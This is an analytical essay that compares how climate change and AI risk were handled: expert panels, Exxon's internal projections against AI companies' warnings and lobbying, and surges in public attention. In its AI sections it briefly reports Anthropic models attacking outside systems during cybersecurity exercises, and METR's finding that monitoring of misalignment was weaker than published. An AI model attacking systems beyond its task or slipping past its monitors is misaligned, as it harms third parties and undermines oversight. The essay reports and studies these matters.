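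Two days after the EPA's report came out, the Academy released *Changing Climate*, the study Congress had ordered. Its chairman, the physicist William Nierenberg, advised "concern, but not panic". President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, endorsed the study and called the EPA report "unwarranted and unnecessarily alarmist". David Lipsky collects the coverage in the notes to his book *The Parrot and the Igloo*. The Wall Street Journal's headline included the phrase "A Degree Of Reassurance", and the New York Times printed excerpts from the Academy's summary. In its 28 October editorial, *Polar alarum*, The Christian Science Monitor regretted that officials and experts had largely dismissed the EPA report. The paper argued that the EPA had at least asked what to do about coal, while the Academy had avoided the question.

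| | EPA | National Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles | By 2060 | Around 2070 |
| Warming | 2 °C by about 2040, 5 °C by 2100 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C for a doubling, more probably towards the lower end |
| Sea-level rise | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 | About 70 cm in 100 years |
| Changes to energy policy | None both effective and feasible | None yet |
| Main advice | Study adaptation and climate sensitivity | Study the problem and alternative fuels |

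People still disagree about how much the two reports differed. Seidel thinks their underlying science was "probably 98 per cent identical". Nierenberg and colleagues say the reports reached very different scientific conclusions, and that the Academy's projections were much closer to the 2007 scientific consensus. At the time, Joseph Smagorinsky, who wrote the Academy's chapter on climate models, accused the EPA of being "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers".

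The two reports' estimates partly agree. Their doubling dates are about ten years apart, and the Academy's sea-level estimate falls inside the EPA's range. But the EPA's highest sea-level figure is more than five times the Academy's, and its temperatures are well above what the Academy thought likely. Their policy advice hardly differed, since neither body recommended burning less fuel. Keyworth could use one report against the other mainly because they differed in tone.

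Both may have been too pessimistic about what policy could do. A conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also titled *Can we delay a greenhouse warming*, disputed the common view that the EPA's answer was "not much", citing the poorly understood role of methane and nitrous oxide. Four years later Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, a research group, modelled policies for all the major greenhouse gases. He concluded that action could reduce the warming and that a 30-year delay would add between 0.25 and 0.8 °C (converted from the Fahrenheit figures in the Los Angeles Times, 1987).

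### How the Academy's committee reached its calm conclusion

Because Congress had asked about economic and social effects as well as the climate, the committee included two economists alongside its natural scientists. Nobody on it could judge the whole subject, so the members wrote separate chapters, each with its own reviewers. They jointly signed only a 90-page synthesis, which Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, drafted and Nierenberg edited. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, and Gary Yohe projected emissions. Roger Revelle covered sea level, and Schelling alone covered the effects on society.

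The synthesis was calmer than parts of the chapters it summarized. In those chapters, the committee's members warned that some effects could divide the world's nations, but the synthesis ended with the suggestion that carbon dioxide might encourage countries to cooperate.

The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell blamed the chairman, Nierenberg, for this. In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), they argued that he accepted the physics but did not think warming was a problem, because he believed people would adapt. In their account, he favoured the economists over the worried physical scientists and so challenged an emerging consensus that action was needed.

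Nierenberg and colleagues answered two years later. Nicolas Nierenberg is the chairman's son, so their paper should be read with care, but its evidence is specific. Minutes from March 1982 show the committee agreeing that "talk about mitigation is premature", a year before Ausubel began the synthesis. The suggestion that climate sensitivity was probably low came from a separate panel on detecting the warming. Revelle, supposedly one of the worried scientists, told colleagues that extra carbon dioxide would probably help farms that relied on rain. All but two of the outside reviewers thought the draft was well balanced. One wanted it to do more to dispel "extreme visions" of climate change. The other, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the message was "let's cool it" and wanted the committee to recommend nuclear power.

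This largely refutes the charge that William Nierenberg overrode his colleagues. No record of a dissenting member has been found, and there was little sign in 1980 of a consensus for cutting emissions. Whether the synthesis was too reassuring remains unsettled. Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the draft that the reviewers saw, so they could not trace how the criticisms changed it. The synthesis's calm tone also depended most on how well societies would cope, a question the committee had left mainly to one economist. William Nierenberg spent much of his later life fighting what he considered exaggerated concern about warming. That may explain why historians looked for a motive for his actions in 1983, but it is weak evidence of what he intended then.

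Climate scientists soon stopped advising governments to wait. At a 1980 meeting in Villach, Austria, scientists had said it was premature to plan any control of carbon dioxide. When scientists met there again in 1985, they also counted the other greenhouse gases and found that the combined effect could equal that of doubled carbon dioxide by the 2030s. They urged governments to start examining policies and raised the possibility of a treaty.

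### AI researchers examine their own field

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American scientific society for the field, set up a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the association's president, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nearly all of its two dozen or so members were AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, who later compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

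In an interim report that August, the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. Members still saw value in research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. The panel also recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The New York Times nevertheless covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

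Horvitz later funded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which appoints a new panel every few years. The first panel had 17 members, led by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. Five members, including Stone, had also sat on the 2009 panel. The 2016 panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, or was likely to in the near future. Most of the report covered uses of AI in areas such as transport, health care and policing. The panel recommended more technical expertise in government and more money for research on AI's social effects, and thought that regulating AI in general would be a mistake.

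The following month, a committee of federal officials under the White House science office published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, after a series of public workshops. The officials agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. They argued that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, they said, it should work on the safety and security problems of existing systems and pay for long-term research. They also asked companies to keep the government informed of progress towards major milestones.

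The argument had some merit, since work on badly stated goals in existing systems might well help with more capable ones. But nobody could yet practise on a system that resisted correction, so near-term safety work could at most prepare for part of the danger. The officials gave the rest some attention in a federal research plan they published the same day, which called for work on systems that rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during testing.

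Little changed in the next five years. Stanford's second panel, in September 2021, named over-reliance on technology, biased decisions and disinformation among AI's most pressing dangers. The British government went a little further that month, stating in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk from AGI seriously, but it proposed no binding rule to deal with it.

### Denial, delay and adaptation

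None of these panels flatly denied the danger. The 2009 AI panel came closest, since it doubted that machines would escape control at all and wanted the public to hear that. By 2016 both American panels were mainly postponing the question. The Academy also put off decisions in 1983, but it accepted that the warming was coming and treated much of the damage as something societies could adapt to. The AI panels had less use for the idea of adaptation. People can move a farm or build a sea wall as the water rises, but they may have no later chance to adjust if a machine escapes human control.

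The climate panels drew on physicists, meteorologists and economists, few of whom made their living from fossil fuels, while the AI panels consisted mostly of people who built the technology. The AI panelists knew better than anyone how severely limited the technology was in 2009 and 2016, but public fear could also damage their careers and funding.

Even so, the panels' conclusions sound alike, and Henderson (2020) offers a reason in *Between complacency and panic*. He traces the phrase in his title to American civil defence in the 1950s. Officials feared that panicking citizens would be useless in a nuclear attack and that complacent ones would not prepare for it, so they tried to keep the public between the two. Scientists used the same language about radioactive fallout and then about pollution. In 1973 Philip Handler, the Academy's president, co-wrote an article called "Between complacency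 and panic" that sought an approach acceptable to both industry and environmentalists. That year President Richard Nixon, who was privately growing hostile to environmental causes, claimed a middle ground "between the Cassandras and the Pollyannas".

In July 1977 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, warned him that climate change could have catastrophic effects on harvests and force people to migrate. Press recommended a policy that was "neither complacent nor panicky", which in practice meant more research. That month a National Academy of Sciences panel under Roger Revelle considered an eventual warming of more than 6 °C if fossil fuel use kept growing, and it too advised against both panic and complacency. In 1983 an Academy committee under William Nierenberg expected far less warming but gave the same advice in nearly the same words.

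Committee members who disagree about the size of the danger can all sign on to this middle position, because it only has to fall between the views of the most and least worried people in the debate. Officials get an inexpensive policy that sounds responsible, and scientists get funding without being accused of alarmism. In Henderson's account, Handler and his colleagues also feared that exaggeration would destroy public trust in experts. The AI panels never used the phrase, but the 2009 panel took the same position when it recommended both reassuring the public and studying how to keep machines under control.

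A panel's moderate conclusion is poor evidence that a danger is moderate. Such a conclusion can still be correct, and the Academy's projections did hold up better than the EPA's. Later climate panels could check Charney's range against new measurements, and they had a reason to change their advice when scientists added more gases to the calculation in 1985. The AI panels published no estimate of how likely a loss of control was and named no result that would have made them more worried.

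## What companies knew and what they said: oil firms from 1977, AI developers from 2015

While the first climate panels met, the oil company Exxon was doing its own research on carbon dioxide. Its scientists reached much the same conclusions as Charney's panel, but the company later told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. The founders of the leading AI companies, by contrast, said publicly that the technology might end human life and then set out to build it.

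### Research inside Exxon and Shell

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist in Exxon's research division, told the company's top executives that people were most likely changing the climate by burning fossil fuels. In a written version the next year, he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2 to 3 °C, and the poles by far more. He thought people had five to ten years before they might need to make hard decisions about energy.

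In 1979, Exxon fitted its supertanker Esso Atlantic with instruments, according to InsideClimate News, which published the documents in 2015. The instruments recorded carbon dioxide in the air and surface water on voyages between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. Exxon wanted to learn how quickly the oceans absorb the gas, which Revelle and Suess had tried to estimate in 1957. By 1982, the company was concentrating on computer models instead.

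Shell's staff wrote a confidential report called *The Greenhouse Effect*, dated 1988, which the Dutch journalist Jelmer Mommers made public thirty years later. They calculated that Shell's own products accounted for about 4 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1984. They also warned that by the time anyone could detect the warming, "it could be too late to take effective countermeasures".

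### How accurate Exxon's projections were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's projections with the warming that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for projections that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels they were based on. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran, usually alongside academic partners, and copied the other four from outside research.

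Supran and colleagues digitised the graphs and compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication to 2019, or to its last year if that came sooner. One comparison used the warming per decade. But a scientist can understand the climate well and still misjudge how much coal people will burn, so a second comparison allowed for errors in the assumed emissions:

implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ change in forcing)

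The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. If a model projected 0.9 °C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, its implied response would be 2.2 °C per doubling. This implied response is lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans have not finished warming. A projection counted as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

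| What Supran and colleagues counted | Accurate on warming per decade | Accurate on implied response |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 distinct sets of projections | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

The headline finding that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate is based on the lowest and highest of these four figures. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, which matches the academic and government projections of the period.

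Supran and colleagues also scored each projection by comparing its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent for warming over time. The projections that James Hansen showed Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

The accuracy test is easier to pass with wide error bars. Only three of the 12 sets had no error bars, and two of those failed on warming per decade. Black's 1977 graph, from the most famous of the briefings, was the weakest projection. It overestimated the warming and, once the test allowed for emissions, did worse than the no-warming forecast. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert help in some lawsuits against oil companies, but other researchers can repeat the comparison from the same documents.

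### What ExxonMobil told the public

Exxon's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 Lee Raymond, chief executive of ExxonMobil, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". In a 2005 television interview he mentioned sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still described the main causes of climate change as uncertain. These statements were part of a wider industry campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

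ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong. A spokesman cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge rejected the state's fraud case and praised the company's executives for their diligence. The company had also complained for years that critics picked a few phrases out of its files and ignored the research it had published.

The complaint has some basis. Five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed papers, so Exxon did not hide all its research, and its scientists knew about as much as university scientists. The New York ruling is less relevant because the case concerned what ExxonMobil told investors about the future cost of carbon rules, and the judge wrote that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. Neither argument explains why Raymond dismissed climate prediction when his own scientists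 had been doing it for two decades. Executives knew in 1982 that their own experts expected substantial warming, though nobody could have known then that the projections would prove accurate. PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) quotes Supran calling the result the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim that critics had falsely accused it.

### Founders who warned and built

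In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he predicted, more flippantly, that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Elon Musk, another co-founder, had been issuing similar warnings. By May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction risk, public warnings had become normal among the companies that train the most capable models.

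Concern about AI risk was never universal in the technology industry. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, said he had never worried about the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI softened his tone. He said in late 2023 that he did not expect humanity to go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction.

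Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given the fullest defence of building a technology one fears. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word warning about AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found its remedies more useful than its alarms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers behave, so a careful leading company can make its rivals more careful because they compete for the same researchers. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

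He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. But he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

The argument has some basis, since one developer's safety methods can protect people from another developer's systems if the other developer adopts them. But it can also justify nearly any step that keeps Anthropic ahead, including steps that a worried company would otherwise avoid. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

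### Lobbying and political money

In 2022, as the European Union drafted its AI Act, OpenAI told officials in a document that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine obtained the document and reported on it in June 2023, when Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. He had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but soon withdrew the remark. Later that year the French developer Mistral, with its government's support, pushed to exempt general-purpose models from most binding requirements.

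California's SB 1047 was a clearer test because it dealt specifically with catastrophe. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have made them liable for mass harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes that reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators adopted many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

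AI companies, executives and investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set up separate groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

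Anthropic's record drew criticism in October 2026, after a federal bill it had drafted was leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the bill would have overridden a good deal of state law and was not clearly better than no bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine complaints against the company, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the removal of an earlier promise to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risks.

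Amodei answered Calvin at length, defending the computing deals as ordinary business and the changed promise as necessary flexibility. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better. He said in the company's favour that it had lost customers over its safeguards against biological weapons and had supported SB 53, a later and milder California law. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than legislators passed.

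Exxon's lobbying was consistent with its public doubts, but the AI companies' lobbying was not always consistent with their public warnings. OpenAI called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, then opposed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Anthropic supported some binding rules and tried to limit others. A company could sincerely fear AI and still think SB 1047 was badly written, but companies usually find fault with the specific rule that would bind them.

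### What AI companies keep private

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies hold substantial private information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are, and have little obligation to share it. Confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking. A month earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

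The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing such agreements against risk-related criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and promise not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. Their letter is good evidence that insiders could not speak freely, but it disclosed no secret findings and so is little evidence of what they would have said.

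Since then, outsiders have seen more of what Anthropic knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts blacked out, covers both misuse and misalignment (models acting on aims their makers don't want). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

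Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring of its own models look weaker than it did in the published evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

About two weeks later the redactions were much heavier. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which bears on Good's idea of machines that design better machines. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible reason, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same one, and outside readers cannot tell the difference. In its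 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private figures seem to have differed little. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In private, its central estimate was just under double, and it considered more than double plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

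Anthropic has also played down evidence in a way that more closely resembles Exxon's conduct. After its models attacked outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Calvin, the company later retreated from the letter.

But Anthropic has also published facts that nobody outside the company could have found, while Exxon never volunteered anything comparable about its oil. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on Anthropic's August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. In the same report, Anthropic raised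 its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### A six-week delay and a lawsuit

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files needed to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

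Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the step but thought it far too small. The group estimated with its model that the step would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore a deal with China. They want developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate that deal.

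Both estimates can be right. A six-week delay may cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue and still barely affect when somebody builds a dangerous system, because its competitors keep working. The delay is therefore better evidence that Amodei means what he says than that his company can reduce the danger by itself.

Competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit does not prove that the companies agreed on anything, but it gives cautious companies a reason not to coordinate with rivals and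 reluctant ones an excuse not to.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In *Is AI digital coal?*, the futurist Steffen (2026) finds many parallels between the two crises but thinks the comparison fails here. He asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. He suggests that some people in AI describe the worst outcomes because this makes their expertise or property seem more important.

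Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product. He accepts that the risks may be real and the warnings sincere. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and insisted that its staff's fears were not a marketing stunt. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may infer that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can also do office work.

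Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that AI companies talk about future catastrophe to distract regulators. Tobacco companies asked for more research into present harm, whereas AI companies, in his view, want to make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and to seem the only ones able to control what they have built. He notes that technology executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe one themselves. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also blames journalists for letting the industry set the terms of the debate and assuming that the people who make a technology must understand its dangers best.

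Ball partly answers this himself by pointing out that Bostrom's book and Hawking's warnings came years earlier. Wiener published his warning in 1960, when no company had an AI product to advertise. Kayser-Bril also overstates how new the subject was to governments. He writes that official documents from before 2023 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but White House officials had considered fears of superintelligence in 2016, though they set them aside. The companies did not invent the warning, but they could still be promoting an old and honest idea because it is useful to them.

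Many of the people who give the warning have no AI company to promote. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are university researchers, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Their careers and reputations may still benefit from public concern, as Steffen's remark about expertise implies, but they don't gain from chatbot sales. The richest companies also don't behave as the marketing theory predicts. If talk of extinction helped sell AI, Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang would have had good reason to join in, but they did the opposite. Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so the companies seem to emphasize convenience when selling to ordinary customers.

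The companies' resistance to rules makes a plot to capture regulation unlikely. If OpenAI had raised the alarm to obtain rules that only large companies could afford, it should have wanted something close to SB 1047, yet it lobbied against the bill. The resistance fits better with a version of the theory in which a company gains a reputation for candour from its warnings but would prefer to avoid the rules they might lead to. Kayser-Bril offers no document showing that executives planned a distraction, and he thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

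### How much a company's warning proves

A statement is strong evidence of danger only if the speaker would be unlikely to make it if there were no danger. An unwelcome private finding therefore deserves more weight than a public warning that also helps the company. As an invented example, suppose a company would warn the public in 8 cases out of 10 if its product were dangerous, and in 6 out of 10 if it were not, because warnings attract staff and investors. Someone who began at even odds should put the chance of danger at 57 percent (8 ÷ 14) after hearing the warning. Suppose the company's scientists would privately report a serious danger in 7 cases out of 10 if it existed, and in 1 out of 10 if it did not. Starting again from even odds, the same person should put the chance at 88 percent (7 ÷ 8) after reading such a report.

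Exxon's memos were also useful because they contained projections that others could later check against measured temperatures. Even so, they added little to the case for global warming, which university and government scientists had already made in public. They are mainly evidence of what the executives knew when they said otherwise, which is why they matter so much in court.

The AI executives' warnings are likewise mostly evidence about the executives. They show that well-informed people take catastrophe seriously, and those people could hardly claim later that nobody had told them. But the warnings don't establish how likely catastrophe is, since an executive's fear may rest on the same untested arguments that Bostrom published. The closest equivalent to Exxon's memos is the evidence that METR read and the public could not. According to METR, that evidence is somewhat more worrying than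 Anthropic's published version but doesn't contradict the company's conclusion that the risk in the summer of 2026 was low.

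## Sudden jumps in public attention: 1988, 2023 and 2026

Scientists and official panels had studied global warming for years before most Americans heard of it, and AI risk also had a small audience for a long time. Global warming became front-page news within weeks in the summer of 1988, as did AI risk in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026. Each time, the people raising the alarm were mostly repeating what they or their colleagues had already said.

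### Why attention rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern in public attention in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay prompted by the American environmental movement. At first a problem worries experts but few other people. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem if it tries. Their interest fades once they realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, particularly if the problem comes from something that benefits many of them. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer problem replaces it in the headlines. The old problem then gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and programmes that governments created during the alarm usually survive.

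The political scientist John Kingdon was more interested in what governments do. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three things develop largely independently: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have worked out in advance, and political conditions such as an election or a change in the national mood. A new policy becomes likely when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a window. Windows close quickly, so the people who get results tend to be those who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

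Both accounts are easy to fit to events afterwards, but they lead to different expectations. Downs's account implies that interest should fall once the costs become clear, even if the problem remains unsolved. Kingdon's implies that a burst of attention should pass with little result if nobody has a workable proposal.

### The summer of 1988

In November 1987 James Hansen gave a Senate committee much the same message that made him famous seven months later. The weather was cool, and few reporters took notice.

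By June 1988 a severe drought was ruining crops across much of the United States, and barges were running aground in the Mississippi. Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado arranged a hearing for 23 June, when the temperature in Washington came close to 100 °F (38 °C). Hansen testified that he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was a real trend and not natural variation. He told reporters afterwards that it was time to "stop waffling". The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day. Wirth eventually admitted that he had been wrong to say that his staff left the windows open overnight to make the room hotter.

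Four days after the hearing, more than 300 scientists and officials from 46 countries met in Toronto. They compared the possible consequences of changing the atmosphere to those of nuclear war and called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. In January 1989, Time magazine named the endangered Earth "Planet of the Year" instead of choosing a person, as it usually did.

In a 2007 review of two decades of American surveys, Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers found that the share of people who had heard or read about the greenhouse effect rose from 39 percent in 1986 to 58 percent in 1988 and about three-quarters by 1990.

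The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 1992 that the weather had done more than the scientists to alarm the public, since the scientists' claims had been available for years. The contrast between Hansen's two appearances supports his argument. Hansen's warning was correct and gained its audience largely because of the drought, but the drought was poor evidence for global warming. Hansen said that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, and by the end of 1988 Kevin Trenberth and colleagues had traced this one mainly to unusual temperatures in the tropical Pacific.

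Kingdon's account fits the summer of 1988 fairly well. The drought gave officials a problem they could see, and the presidential election gave candidates a reason to make promises. The proposals were weaker, because the Toronto conference had a target but no agreed way of reaching it, and no government had committed to it.

The decline also looks much as Downs would have expected. Allan Mazur counted news stories about global environmental hazards and found heavy coverage in the late 1980s and much less between 1992 and 1996. Katherine McComas and James Shanahan studied articles in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1980 to 1995. As coverage grew, the articles focused on the dangers of warming, but later they gave more space to disagreements among scientists and the cost of acting. This is the change of subject that Downs described, although a recession and the Gulf War were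 also taking up news space by then.

Americans kept worrying about the greenhouse effect for several years after newspapers reduced their coverage of it. Gallup found that 35 percent worried "a great deal" about it in both 1989 and 1991. The figure had dropped to about 24 percent by 1997.

### The spring of 2023

The jump in public attention to AI began when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within about two months. People who had never read Wiener or Bostrom could now see for themselves a machine write fluent essays and computer code.

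On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. At the start of May, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google. Hinton said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

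Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives the organisers' reasons for keeping it so short. The signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and Dan Hendrycks, who ran the centre, thought a long list of remedies would dilute the message.

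The statement's brevity helped to attract signatures, but Kingdon's account suggests that it also had a drawback. The statement described a problem without proposing a solution, so officials who accepted it still had to work out what to do. The pause letter did contain a proposal, but the companies ignored it. Governments could quickly agree on a meeting. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted his country to lead on AI safety, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but accepted no binding limits on them.

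The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The question covers unease about AI generally, including its effects on jobs and privacy, so the rise alone is weak evidence of growing concern about extinction.

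### Whether interest faded in 2024 and 2025

Attention to extinction risk fell quickly, and Google searches for the subject had dropped back by the end of 2023. Governments' attention shifted too. The meeting at Bletchley had been called the "AI Safety Summit", but the one in Paris in February 2025 was called the "AI Action Summit" and gave much more time to investment and economic benefits.

General worry about AI followed a different pattern. Pew's figure barely changed, from 51 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. Fox News found in late 2025 that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a larger change in Quinnipiac University surveys, where the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and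 March 2026, to 55 percent. Gallup (2026) is a partial exception, because it found that attitudes to AI had been improving before the improvement slowed.

Few of the many AI polls allow comparisons like these. Our World in Data points out that most surveys record opinion only once, which makes it hard to tell a trend from a change in the question. Still, the surveys that did repeat a question show little sign that worry collapsed. Downs's cycle fits news about extinction after 2023 much better than it fits how people felt about AI, and the same was true of climate between 1989 and 1991.

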